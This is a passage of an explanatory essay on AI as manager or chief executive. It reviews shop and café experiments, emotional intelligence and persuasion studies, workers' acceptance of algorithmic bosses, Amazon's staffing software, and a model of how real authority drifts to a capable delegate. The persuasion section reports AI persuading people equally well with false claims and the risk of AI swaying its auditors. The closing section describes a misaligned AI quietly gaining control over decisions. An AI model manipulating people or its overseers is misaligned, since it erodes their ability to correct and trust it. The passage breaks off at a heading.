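In this phase, Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, named Seymour Cash, to set targets for the agent that ran the shop and keep it from giving away money. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic doubted that the chief executive had helped the business much. Both agents used the same underlying model, and a boss with the same weaknesses as its subordinate is poorly placed to catch the subordinate's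 mistakes.

Staff could still mislead the agents. One employee nearly got the shop to sign a contract to buy onions in future at a fixed price, before another pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. The agent also offered someone a job as a security guard at less than California's minimum wage. In both cases the agent had wide freedom to decide, and the real safeguard was a person who happened to know the law.

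Andon Labs has since put two agents, Luna and Mona, in charge of physical retail businesses. Mona appears to run the company's café in Stockholm. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona brought in sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, a few thousand dollars, and that it closes business deals, accepts promotional offers and hosts events. It ran one event at a loss in return for publicity, which could be a good choice and one that a human café owner might well make. But sales of this size don't show that the café makes a profit or could pay its rent. The agents also cannot stock shelves or hand over coffee, so both businesses need people on the premises, who may correct the agents' mistakes before they appear in any accounts.

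Skyfall AI, another start-up, plans to go much further by buying an existing company and installing an AI as its chief executive. That would be a more informative experiment than opening a new shop, because an existing company has customers, debts, habits and employees who remember how things worked before. The AI's results could also be compared with the company's earlier accounts. Until the AI has run such a company for some time, the plan is evidence only of Skyfall's confidence.

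### Leading research inside an AI company

Anthropic has made the largest claim about AI in a leading role. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. If the figure is accurate, an AI is directing a substantial part of the work that Anthropic's business depends on.

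People supervise the work that Claude leads, so an AI does not make the final decisions. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings. A model may judge Claude's share of a colleague's project more accurately than a tired engineer would, but it may also overrate work that resembles its own. An outside reviewer could check this by reading a sample of the projects. Until someone does, the sharp rise since February is more convincing than the exact percentage.

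Leading a piece of research is also different from leading the company that pays for it. A research project has a question, a budget and a supervisor who can stop it. Whoever runs Anthropic has to decide how much research to do, when a model is safe to release and what to tell investors. The figure is not evidence that Claude makes any of those decisions.

### What an executive does that nobody has tested

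AI agents have so far done best at quantitative operating decisions. They can set prices, order stock, divide an advertising budget, bargain by email and forecast cash, and the best can keep this up for a simulated year or more. But the same agent can do very well in one attempt and ruin the company in the next. A board would find such inconsistency hard to accept in a human candidate, although it might matter less to an investor who could own fifty small companies and let some fail.

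Neither simulation tested whether AI can set an organisation's goals. In both, the testers chose the goal and measured it only by a bank balance. The agents never had to decide whether the company should grow or pay its owners, or what it should refuse to do for money. When Sol left NovaMind with no customers, it was following the goal it had, and nobody had given it a reason to ask whether that goal was sensible.

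Chen and colleagues also left out legal compliance, security and raising money from investors, which take up much of a real founder's time. They represented the product as one quality score because they found no reliable way to judge an AI's ideas for changing it. To explain the kind of intelligence they wanted to measure, they gave the example of Steve Jobs, who rescued Apple in 1997 by cutting its range to four kinds of computer. NovaMind's agent can raise the quality score or change the price of a plan, but it cannot decide, as Jobs did, that the company has been making the wrong products.

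The simulation also leaves out employees almost entirely. An agent can improve customer support simply by spending more on it. A human chief executive who approves the same increase still has to hire people, persuade the good ones to stay, and deal with conflicts between team leaders.

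## Whether AI can do the emotional work of leadership

The simulated companies had almost no employees, but in most organisations a leader spends much of the week dealing with people. She has to notice that a good engineer is about to resign, comfort somebody whose father has died, tell a popular colleague that his work is poor, settle a quarrel between two departments, and get everyone to work hard on a plan they did not choose. An AI that was very good at setting prices but could do none of this would still need a person to persuade the staff to accept its decisions.

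This emotional work involves three abilities that people often confuse. The first is recognising an emotion, which means working out what somebody feels and why. The second is responding in a way that helps. The third is having feelings of one's own, such as sadness for a grieving colleague. People can have one without the others. A con man may recognise fear accurately without feeling any sympathy, and a devoted friend who feels a great deal may still say the wrong thing. Emotional intelligence tests cover only recognising and responding, so a high score does not show whether an AI feels anything.

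### The argument that AI could do it better

Van Quaquebeke and Gerpott, the management scholars who expect AI to replace human leaders, use self-determination theory to explain what makes people work willingly. According to the theory, everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy (the sense of acting by one's own choice), competence (the sense of being good at something) and relatedness (the sense of belonging with other people). Good leaders motivate people by meeting these needs, and employees whose work meets them tend to be more engaged and satisfied.

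In their shorter piece, Van Quaquebeke and Gerpott describe many leaders as stressed, overworked, inattentive, unwittingly unfair or not very empathetic. A future AI could record every important detail about an employee and take it into account. They argue that many people are also less hesitant to open up to a computer than to a person, and that online therapy already makes use of this. They conclude that AI will probably do a better job than the average leader, which is much easier than doing better than a good one.

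An AI would also have far more time. A manager who meets each of her twelve staff for half an hour a week spends six hours in these meetings, and they are the first she cancels when she is busy. An AI could talk to all twelve at once, at any time of day or night.

The 2023 article describes itself as an opinion piece, and much of it is prediction. Human bosses often lead poorly, which leaves room for improvement but doesn't show that an AI would do better. The three needs can also conflict. An AI has to collect a lot of personal detail to give personal attention, and an employee who knows that her boss records every remark may feel watched and less autonomous.

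Van Quaquebeke and Gerpott sort a leader's tasks into those AI can do, those it may help with, and those the leader must do personally because they are ethically, emotionally or relationally complex, according to a summary in Staniszewska and Galindo's *The future of leadership in the era of AI* (2025). Leadership scholars are most sceptical about AI's ability to create a vision and inspire people to pursue it, but Van Quaquebeke and Gerpott think AI could eventually do that too.

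### Replies to the argument

Gerpott and Schyns later set out a pessimistic and an optimistic reply. On the pessimistic view, organisations use the time AI saves to demand more output, and employees end up lonelier and no happier than before. Someone who writes to her boss about a personal problem and gets an obviously AI-generated answer may feel unseen.

The optimistic reply rests partly on a shortage of people willing to lead. In a 2021 survey by Boston Consulting Group, only 14 per cent of non-leaders in four European countries said they would consider a formal leadership role. If few people want the job and many do it poorly, AI could fill a gap. Human leaders could then concentrate on decisions under uncertainty and on being physically present with their staff, such as at a weekly team lunch. Gerpott co-wrote the original article, so the reply is more a refinement of its argument than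 independent criticism.

In a discussion paper that has not been refereed, Staniszewska and Galindo put more weight on responsibility. If AI tools let every employee take on some leadership, it may become unclear who answers for a mistake. They also describe accountability as something "that only the conscious mind can perform". They do not defend this claim at length, and it concerns who should answer for decisions more than who can comfort or motivate people.

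### What emotional intelligence tests show

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six language models: DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of ChatGPT (4 and o1). Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. Each test has 20 to 44 short multiple-choice scenarios. In one scenario, a colleague says he is losing his job and starts to cry. The test-taker has a meeting in ten minutes and must choose one of five responses.

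| What the test-taker has to do | Models' average score | People's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the most effective action for someone in distress | 78% | 52% |
| Work out which emotion a situation causes | 78% | 60% |
| Identify two mixed or successive emotions | 85% | 67% |
| Choose helpful thoughts about one's own feelings at work | 86% | 56% |
| Respond to another person's feelings at work | 75% | 45% |

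The models averaged 81 per cent and people 56 per cent. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar advantage.

The human scores came from earlier studies of students, university staff and online workers, so the models were not compared with experienced managers. The two workplace tests also asked people what they would think or do. Someone who admits that he would brood loses points even if he knows that brooding doesn't help, while a model has no such habits that could lower its score. In the test about one's own feelings, random guessing would earn 50 per cent, so the human average of 56 was barely better than chance. That low score probably reflects how people usually react as well as how little they know.

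The models may have seen some of the questions during training, because three of the tests are available online in full. But their lead was just as large on the test about one's own feelings, whose questions are under copyright. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, which it could hardly have done well if it had only memorised the answers. When 467 people took the new versions alongside the originals, the two were equally difficult on average. A separate group of raters saw no close resemblance to any original in 88 per cent of the new scenarios.

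The test about other people's feelings has 20 scenarios and five strategies: accommodating, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding. Each strategy is correct in four scenarios, so a model that always gave way to be kind would have scored 20 per cent. The models scored 75 per cent, so on paper they usually chose a firm response when one was correct.

### From a good answer to a good manager

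Knowing when to be firm is easier than being firm. Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive of Anthropic's shop, ran on a later model than the Claude in these tests, yet it gave in to most requests for leniency. Unlike the single character in a test question, real customers and employees come back to ask again, and they learn which arguments work.

The test also supplies facts that a manager would have to find out. A scenario might state that Anna is sad because a colleague got the promotion she wanted. At work, Anna's reports start arriving late in March, and when her manager asks why, she says everything is fine. He has to decide whether to believe her, whom else to ask, and whether asking would embarrass her. If he promises her the next promotion, he has to remember this in November, when a better candidate applies. Multiple-choice questions can't measure whether he keeps the promise, and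 if he breaks it, even a perfect reply in March can do more harm than good.

Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Real emotional situations are often ambiguous or incomplete, small changes in wording can disrupt a model's answers, and most studies test replies to single prompts, not long conversations. The tests also come from Australia and Switzerland, and the answers they score as correct may not be correct in other countries.

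They think AI has an advantage in consistency. People who are tired, moody or busy often do worse than they could, while a model can give its best answer every time. This may partly explain why such tests only weakly predict leadership in people. If an AI always uses the ability it has, the same score could indicate better leadership in an AI than in a person. To find out, researchers would have to put AI and human managers in charge of comparable teams for months and compare resignations, sick leave and the quality of the work.

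### Kind words and the AI label

The evidence on single conversations is better. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who the recipient thought had written it, by telling recipients, sometimes falsely, that it came from a person or an AI. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human ones did, and the AI was better at detecting emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

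A leader known to be an AI would have both the advantage and the handicap. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which reviews this experiment, reports that the two roughly cancelled out when the labels were truthful, so people felt equally heard by the AI and by the human.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the empathic replies, but the researchers told participants that they came from either a human or an AI. People found the "human" replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They valued these replies less if they suspected that the human had used AI. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. An AI manager might therefore do better to tell an employee that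 it has moved a deadline than to express sympathy.

AI's handicap in perceived empathy is modest where researchers have measured it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 350 people rated advice under each of three labels: human, AI, and human with AI. Advice labelled human scored 0.27 standard deviations higher for empathy than advice labelled AI. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen "human" rating would be higher than a randomly chosen "AI" rating about 58 per cent of the time. Advice labelled human with AI scored no higher than advice labelled AI, so managers known to use a chatbot to help write condolences may face the same handicap.

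People's choices are less favourable to AI than their ratings. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement, and that some were willing to wait days or weeks for one. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the same difference in its title. But employees seldom choose their boss, and none of these experiments involved anyone who could set the participant's pay.

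Concealing the AI would remove the disadvantage. Gerpott and Schyns note that people repeatedly react better to AI leadership than to human leadership when they don't know which it is. They still advise against hiding the AI, because trust takes a long time to build and can be lost quickly. A company that hid its AI would also deceive its staff about whether a person was listening to their problems.

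### Persuasion

A leader has to persuade people as well as comfort them. She can order an office closed or the night shift changed, but the change will go better if the staff think it is right.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first released in June 2026) compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human.

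AI moved people's opinions by about 13 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. On the same measure, ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. After two more four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, they still trailed it by about four points. None of the 275 people assessed individually was reliably more persuasive than the average AI.

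The advantage came mostly from how much the AI could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a meeting, an AI would have to speak, and 294 words take about two minutes to say, so it might lose much of this advantage. The researchers did not test speech, and voices and faces may matter in other ways.

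In the fourth experiment, AI and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, which suggests that its advantage did not come from facts alone.

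These effects faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human effect was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. But a leader speaks to the same people every week, and nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations with an AI would sustain the effect or whether people would tire of them.

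The same persuasive skill can be used to manipulate people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People could hardly tell when the AI was wrong, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to their feeling that it had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Persuasion is a legitimate part of leadership when the reasons are true and employees have a fair chance to check them. But the AI in these experiments made an average of 37 factual claims per conversation, more than anyone would have time to check.

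Organisations often discover bad decisions because somebody objects. If an AI leader can persuade most objectors to drop their objections, even valid ones, the organisation loses that warning, though everyone may feel well informed and fairly treated. The AI might also persuade the board that supervises it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems with the wrong objectives could sway the people who audit them. Labelling arguments as AI-written may not help much, because earlier research has not found that it makes them less persuasive. People seem to discount an AI's sympathy more readily than its arguments.

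### Whether a leader has to share the risks and feelings

One objection to AI leadership is that followers need a leader who is in the same position as they are, who can lose a job or a reputation and knows what that is like. This objection would hold even if an AI always found the right words. When a chief executive forgoes her bonus in the year she freezes wages, the staff can see that she is giving something up too. An AI has no bonus to forgo, so it would be saying something untrue if it told them "we are all in this together".

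Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people see AI as unable to feel, care or be emotionally invested in a relationship, and that these abilities make support effective. Anat Perry, who worked on the nine labelling studies, expects this to matter most in moments of deep emotional connection. She adds in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that human messages may also stop seeming sincere once people assume that an AI wrote everything.

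The usual reply is that employees respond to how a boss behaves. They cannot see what a human boss feels either, and many managers feign concern or have severance packages that protect them from the risks their staff face. Employees notice whether the boss remembers what they said, treats them fairly and keeps promises. Some evidence supports this. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites research in which people benefited from talking about their emotions for 25 minutes, whether they believed they were talking to a human or an AI.

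The labelling experiments show that this reply is incomplete, since identical words affected people differently depending on who they thought had written them. Workplace Insight suggests that people value the belief that someone spent time and emotional effort on them. If so, having unlimited time is partly a disadvantage for an AI leader. When a busy manager stays until eight to hear about an employee's divorce, the employee can tell that he matters to her because she could have gone home. An AI that listens for three hours gives up nothing, and the employee knows it would do the same for anyone.

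How much this matters depends on the need. An employee can gain competence from accurate feedback and autonomy from a sensible choice of tasks, and neither requires the boss to feel anything. Relatedness is harder for an AI to provide, but it can come from colleagues, as it already does for many people with a distant boss. The objection is therefore stronger against an AI team leader, who deals with the same few people every day, than against an AI chief executive whom most of the staff never meet. But even a remote chief executive sometimes has to tell a few hundred people in person that their factory is closing.

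## Whether people accept an AI as their superior

If employees ignore a boss's decisions, work around them or carry them out as badly as they can get away with, the boss is not leading, however good the decisions are. For example, a chief executive who announces that a factory will close needs its staff to keep working properly until the last day, and orders alone cannot make them do so.

People can also accept a boss to different degrees. Suppose a boss tells a warehouse worker to leave the packing line and load trailers. She complies if she goes. She trusts the boss if she assumes there is a good reason she can't see. She is committed if she wants the trailers to leave on time and repacks a badly loaded one without being asked. Wages and the threat of dismissal can make her comply, but they rarely make her committed.

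### What people will let a machine decide

In a 2018 online experiment, Min Kyung Lee described management decisions to participants and told them that either a person or an algorithm had made the decisions. Participants thought the algorithm was as fair and trustworthy as a human manager at assigning and scheduling work, which they saw as mechanical tasks. They thought it was less fair at hiring and evaluating people, which they believed needed human judgement.

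Lee's participants only read about the decisions, and people who work under a machine may mind it less than people who imagine doing so. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 field experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers' performance, motivation, sense of fairness and future commitment did not differ significantly between AI and human management. Yet in a survey in the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

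Someone who does online jobs lasting a few minutes has little relationship with a human boss to lose, so the experiment may understate how much a nurse or an engineer would object. The disapproval also matters because people act on such opinions when they choose an employer or vote on joining a union. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, one reason for it is that people consistently feel they have lower status under an algorithm than under a human manager, since being managed by an algorithm suggests that their work is simple.

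A 2013 experiment at the University of Manitoba compared people's obedience to a human and to a robot. Participants had to rename computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. When they wanted to stop, either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. With the human, 86 per cent kept going to the end, compared with 46 per cent with the robot. The experiment had fewer than 30 participants, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is striking that so many people continued a tedious and pointless task at a robot's urging.

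These participants may really have been obeying the university. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, argue that a machine's output can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules, even if the machine doesn't understand its role. People may therefore comply with an AI manager that hasn't won them over, as long as they accept the company's right to choose their boss.

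### Lower pay without much protest

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace in the video game Minecraft, where 382 players worked for real money. Each player made three ten-minute attempts to craft an iron pickaxe while a manager's avatar watched. After each attempt, the manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and these ratings paid nothing, 20 cents and 50 cents respectively.

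| Who rated the workers | Share of "advanced" ratings | Average pay per attempt | Fairness and motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled human player | 46% | 29 cents | – |
| A human with an AI's recommendation | 31% | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| An AI using rules that people had defined | 1% | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| An AI trained on people's ratings of game videos | 1% | 11 cents | Both lower |

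The players had also rated themselves before they started. Those ratings would have earned them about 28 cents per attempt, so the human managers paid roughly what the players thought they deserved. The rule-based AI paid about 40 per cent less than the human managers, but players did not rate it as less fair.

Players felt unfairly treated when a human manager gave them a rating lower than their own opinion of their skill. This link was much weaker under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people find a bad rating less disrespectful when it comes from an impersonal system. The link returned when a human delivered ratings influenced by the same AI. Staff may therefore be angrier about low ratings if a company uses a human figurehead to present an AI's decisions than if it openly puts the AI in charge.

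The evidence on motivation is weaker than the paper's title implies. The harsher AI lowered motivation by 0.14 on the researchers' scale. The estimated drop for the rule-based AI was 0.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a drop of 0.20 to a gain of 0.05. That interval includes both no effect and a drop of 0.14, so the rule-based AI could have lowered motivation as much as the harsher one without the experiment detecting it.

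The players were mostly young men, and the work lasted about 40 minutes. They could not talk to one another, whereas real employees often discover that they are underpaid by comparing wages. Neither AI was a language model that could explain a rating or answer a complaint. A good explanation might make low pay even easier to accept, but it would also give the employee reasons to dispute.

### A manager with a woman's name

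Workers who see an AI as impersonal may still judge it with the prejudices they apply to people. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) put 556 American adults into teams of three and asked them to identify a robber in a cartoon. They told each team that a manager would award £0.50 to the best player, and presented the manager as a human or an AI, and as male, female or of unspecified gender. There was no manager, and the winner was random.

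Before the game, participants generally rated human managers above AI ones. Afterwards, winners rated their manager higher and losers rated theirs lower, whatever kind of manager they had. The losers' ratings fell furthest for AI managers with women's names, and differences between the kinds of manager were statistically significant among men. Among the winners, though, human managers with women's names got the lowest ratings.

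The detailed ranking is uncertain because the groups were small. If the six kinds of manager had equal numbers of participants, about 60 people lost under each, roughly 30 men and 30 women. Participants also saw their manager only as a label and a picture, in an experiment that lasted 12 minutes. Working with the manager for a year might have overcome their prejudice or reinforced it.

Leaving an AI manager's gender unspecified would not necessarily improve how people rate it. Participants who lost also marked down AI managers of unspecified gender, and Cui and Yasseri cite research in which people were more likely to see ChatGPT as male than female.

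### A copy of the boss

An AI can also take on the identity of a manager the staff already know. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, have both released AI avatars of themselves. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied a more ambitious version, which they call a manager clone agent. It learns from a manager's messages and past decisions, imitates how the manager communicates, and attends meetings or makes decisions in the manager's place.

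They held six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers, aged 24 to 45, from industries including technology, healthcare and television. Each participant wrote a short story about a future workplace with clones, and the others responded as if they worked there. The method is good at bringing out hopes and fears that a questionnaire might miss, but it can't show how people would behave towards a real clone.

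Participants hoped that clones would stand in for absent managers, pass information up and down the hierarchy, handle routine approvals, and give more workers regular guidance. A marketing manager imagined sending her clone to an important meeting during a family emergency. Some expected workers to tell a clone things they would not dare tell the boss. They also thought people would be more open with a copy of someone they knew than with a generic AI, so the clone would start with some of the trust people had in the original.

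That trust could disappear if the manager relied on the clone too much. Workers said they would take a one-to-one meeting with a clone as a sign that their work was unimportant, and would lose a chance to make the impression they needed for promotion. One asked why he should respect a manager who "can't be bothered to work with me at all". A vice president thought a clone could take over all the sessions for new employees, which he found repetitive, but a worker with a year or two of experience said that new employees were exactly the people who needed a human.

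Managers worried that they would take the blame for what their clones said, and that they would become unnecessary. In one manager's story, his staff no longer look up when he walks past, because his clone has already given them what they need. He still has his title in the story, but his staff comply with the clone and perhaps trust it.

### Drivers and their apps

Ride-hailing and delivery companies have used software to manage drivers day to day for years. Typically, the app offers a job to a nearby driver, who has a few seconds to accept it. It sets the pay and collects customers' ratings, and drivers with poor ratings can lose access to the platform. The driver may never speak to a human manager. According to research cited by Dong and colleagues, such systems can lead drivers to work longer hours for lower earnings.

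Drivers resist by gaming the system, leaving the platform or organising. The researchers Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson described how Uber drivers coordinated online to log off at the same time so that Uber's pricing software would detect a shortage of drivers and raise fares. Once fares rose, the drivers logged back on.

A human dispatcher might have noticed what the drivers were doing, or heard about it from one of them. Software can learn to detect such tricks, but drivers have little reason to warn it. Yasseri and colleagues point out that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. If so, an AI boss might follow every rule of fair treatment and still get less goodwill than a human would.

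### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon has applied similar methods to its warehouse workers. BloombergQuint reported that the company's algorithms direct their work, set productivity targets and flag those who miss them. Workers described feeling like cogs in a machine that could dismiss them with an automated email. Amazon replied that most processes allow for human oversight or intervention. According to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, the company also said it was "absolutely not true" that software alone was responsible for firing people.

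*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports two years of ethnographic research on how workers in these warehouses respond to productivity targets and managers' interventions. It notes that researchers know much less about employees in traditional workplaces than about gig workers. 404 Media reported that some workers use bots to claim slots of voluntary time off, for which there is fierce competition.

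In 2026, Amazon was testing software that takes over some of warehouse managers' decisions. The system, Full Facility Load Balancing, tracks parcel volumes and forecasts, and recommends moving workers from one part of a warehouse to another. It updates its calculations about every three minutes, according to *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, a Swedish account of the trial in Dagens PS. Amazon estimated internally that wide use of the system could save $193 million and nearly seven million working hours a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the saving would apparently come from paying people for fewer hours.

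Many managers did not follow the recommendations. Newmoney's *Amazon* relays a July 2026 report by Business Insider, which had seen internal documents and chat messages. Soon after the pilot began at one warehouse, a manager asked for the system to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to disable enforcement temporarily.

The managers' main complaint was that the software did not understand the warehouse. It reacted to brief dips in volume that might reverse minutes later, pulled people from critical areas, and left some idle while systems synchronised. According to HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, one manager asked whether it knew that Henry, who is 1.90 metres tall and weighs 113 kilos, was much better at chasing parcels than the small, 67-year-old Henrietta.

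Better knowledge did not explain all the resistance. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the report, says that some managers wanted to keep more workers in their own areas. Amazon acknowledged in its documents that some warehouses had too many staff in certain places or had concealed hours by editing time records. An override looks the same in the data whether the manager knows that the forecast is wrong or wants spare workers for a bad day.

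Amazon concluded internally that recommendations were not enough, and one planning document gave enforcement as the goal for 2026. Another argued that nobody can properly measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. This is partly right, because the software's plan doesn't get a fair test if a manager sends half the workers back. But Amazon could measure the software's accuracy by enforcing the plan in only some warehouses and leaving it optional in similar ones.

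An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider that the report's central premise was wrong. Amazon said it was testing the technology at a small number of American sites, managers still made the final staffing decisions, and the software only gave them better information. It said some of the quoted material consisted of isolated observations from an early planning document and did not reflect how the system now worked. Both accounts could be accurate, since managers may have the final say during a pilot and lose it later. Enforcement would raise compliance because managers could no longer disobey, but it would give them no new reason to trust the software.

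The managers who got enforcement disabled could write directly to the people running the system. A packer whom the software sends to the trailers lacks that influence and would probably have to persuade a manager to object for her.

### When people accept an AI boss, and who can refuse

Lee's results suggest that an AI boss will meet less resistance when its decisions seem objective. People also resist it less when the alternative is a bad human boss. Some experiments that Dong and colleagues review found higher productivity under AI management when workers valued its consistency and impartiality, particularly if they expected a human manager to be biased. Familiarity may also help, since the idea of AI management can be more unpleasant than the experience, but the warehouse managers turned against the software after using it.

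A right of appeal might make an AI boss more acceptable, but the evidence is mostly what people say they want. Participants in workshops run by Hu and colleagues asked for reasons for AI decisions, human review of hiring, promotion and dismissal, and appeals through a union or another third party. An appeal is useful only if the reviewer has time to examine the case and the power to overturn the decision.

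Someone who still dislikes an AI boss can refuse to work for one only if she can afford to lose the job. Managers and workers in the workshops expected companies to bring in more willing people to replace those who openly refused, though one worker thought refusal would succeed in industries where talent is scarce.

Amazon's recent history supports him. When the company was short of warehouse workers, it stopped enforcing some of its strictest rules, according to a former manager in Phoenix quoted by Fortune (2022). The manager said it became "almost impossible to get fired", because managers knew the personnel department would cancel any penalty. NDTV reported that in 2021 Amazon also began averaging workers' idle time over a longer period, so a single long break counted for less. The software could still measure every pause, but the company had less use for the measurements while it struggled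 to fill shifts.

When jobs are scarce, people accept a wider range of orders, and an AI boss can get nearly complete compliance even from staff who resent it. In a warehouse, where software can count parcels per hour, that compliance may be enough to keep the business running. It would not be enough at a company like OpenAI, where researchers, by Altman's account, largely choose their own work. They could easily find another employer, and much of their value lies in their ideas, which a boss cannot produce by giving orders.

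## How decisions pass to AI while people keep the titles

Staff can refuse to work for an AI boss only if they know they have one, and they may not know if a human figurehead holds the title. An organisation can end up with this arrangement simply because a busy manager sensibly checks less and less of a good AI assistant's work.

### Why a sensible superior stops checking

Aghion and Tirole, who drew the distinction between formal and real authority, built a mathematical model of how one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority. A superior has the right to decide, and a delegate investigates the options for her. Aghion and Tirole had people in mind for both roles, but an AI can be the delegate. At first neither party can tell the options apart, and at least one option is so bad that neither would pick at random.

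The superior has probability E of finding out which option is best for her, and E rises with her effort. The delegate has probability e of finding out which option he prefers. If she knows her best option, she chooses it, whatever he proposes. If she doesn't know and he does, she approves his proposal, because it will probably do her some good and anything else would be a blind guess. The delegate then has real authority, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. If neither knows, nothing happens.

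How much she gains from his proposal depends on congruence, the degree to which the delegate's preferred choice also serves her. Congruence, written α, lies between 0 and 1. If her best option is worth B to her, she can expect αB from his favourite. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that both favour the same option, and she gains nothing when they differ. After subtracting g(E), the cost of her effort, her expected gain is:

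EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

More effort makes it likelier that she gets B. But she would have got αeB on average anyway, just by approving what the delegate brought her. She should therefore stop investigating when the extra benefit has fallen to g′(E), the cost of a little more effort:

B(1 − αe) = g′(E)

A person who delegates decisions has less reason to look into things herself as her delegate becomes more capable or shares more of her aims.

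If g(E) = BE²/2, so that each further bit of certainty takes her more effort than the last, the condition becomes E = 1 − αe. The table compares two delegates, both with a congruence of 0.9.

| | Weaker delegate (e = 0.5) | Stronger delegate (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Superior knows her best option and chooses it | 55% | 14.5% |
| Delegate has real authority | 22.5% | 81% |
| Neither knows, and nothing happens | 22.5% | 4% |
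| Superior's gain, after the cost of her effort | 0.60B | 0.87B |

If a company replaces the weaker delegate (a human analyst, say) with the stronger one (an AI), the superior goes from making most of the decisions to making about one in seven. She keeps her title, her office and her right to overrule. She is also more than 40 per cent better off, so she has no reason to regret the change.

Overload increases the AI's real authority further. An AI can produce far more proposals than an analyst can, which leaves the superior less time for each. If this makes each one twice as burdensome to investigate, E falls to about 7 per cent and the AI's real authority rises to 88 per cent. Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives, by which time they can do little except approve it.

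### What misplaced trust costs

The superior in the table was right about her delegate's α. Suppose instead that she believes α is 0.9 when it is really 0.3. For example, the AI might favour projects that improve the next quarter's figures, while she cares about the next ten years.

Because she trusts the AI, she still investigates enough to know her best option only 14.5 per cent of the time. She expects about 8 decisions in 100 to go against her wishes, but 57 do. Net of her effort, she gains 0.38B, less than half of the 0.87B she expected. If she had known the true congruence, she would have raised E to 71.5 per cent and gained 0.54B. Her mistake therefore loses her 0.16B, or 30 per cent of what she could have gained. Even without a delegate she would have done better in this example, because she would have investigated everything herself and gained 0.5B.

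The general formula for the loss is Be²(error in α)²/2. The same misjudgement causes a loss of only 0.045B with the weaker delegate, so the loss more than triples when the delegate's ability rises from 0.5 to 0.95. A capable assistant with the wrong aims does more damage than a less capable one because more of its proposals go through.

The model covers a single decision, but over many decisions she might find out. In every hundred decisions, she could compare about 14 of the AI's proposals with a choice of her own. They would differ in nearly ten of those 14 cases, when she expected one or two. But she would not see this disagreement if she read the AI's proposal before forming her own view and let it persuade her. She would also miss it if the AI served her well on the subjects she understood and badly on the others, because she could compare choices only on the subjects she understood.

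Formal authority can still be useful to a superior who doesn't know the best option. Aghion and Tirole describe a case with three serious options, one of which would harm her. If her delegate can supply evidence she can verify, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful one. He will still choose between the other two, because she won't know which is better, but she has avoided the worst outcome with little effort. A manager who cannot match an AI's analysis could use the same method, as long as she or somebody else can check the evidence.

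### Why the title stays behind

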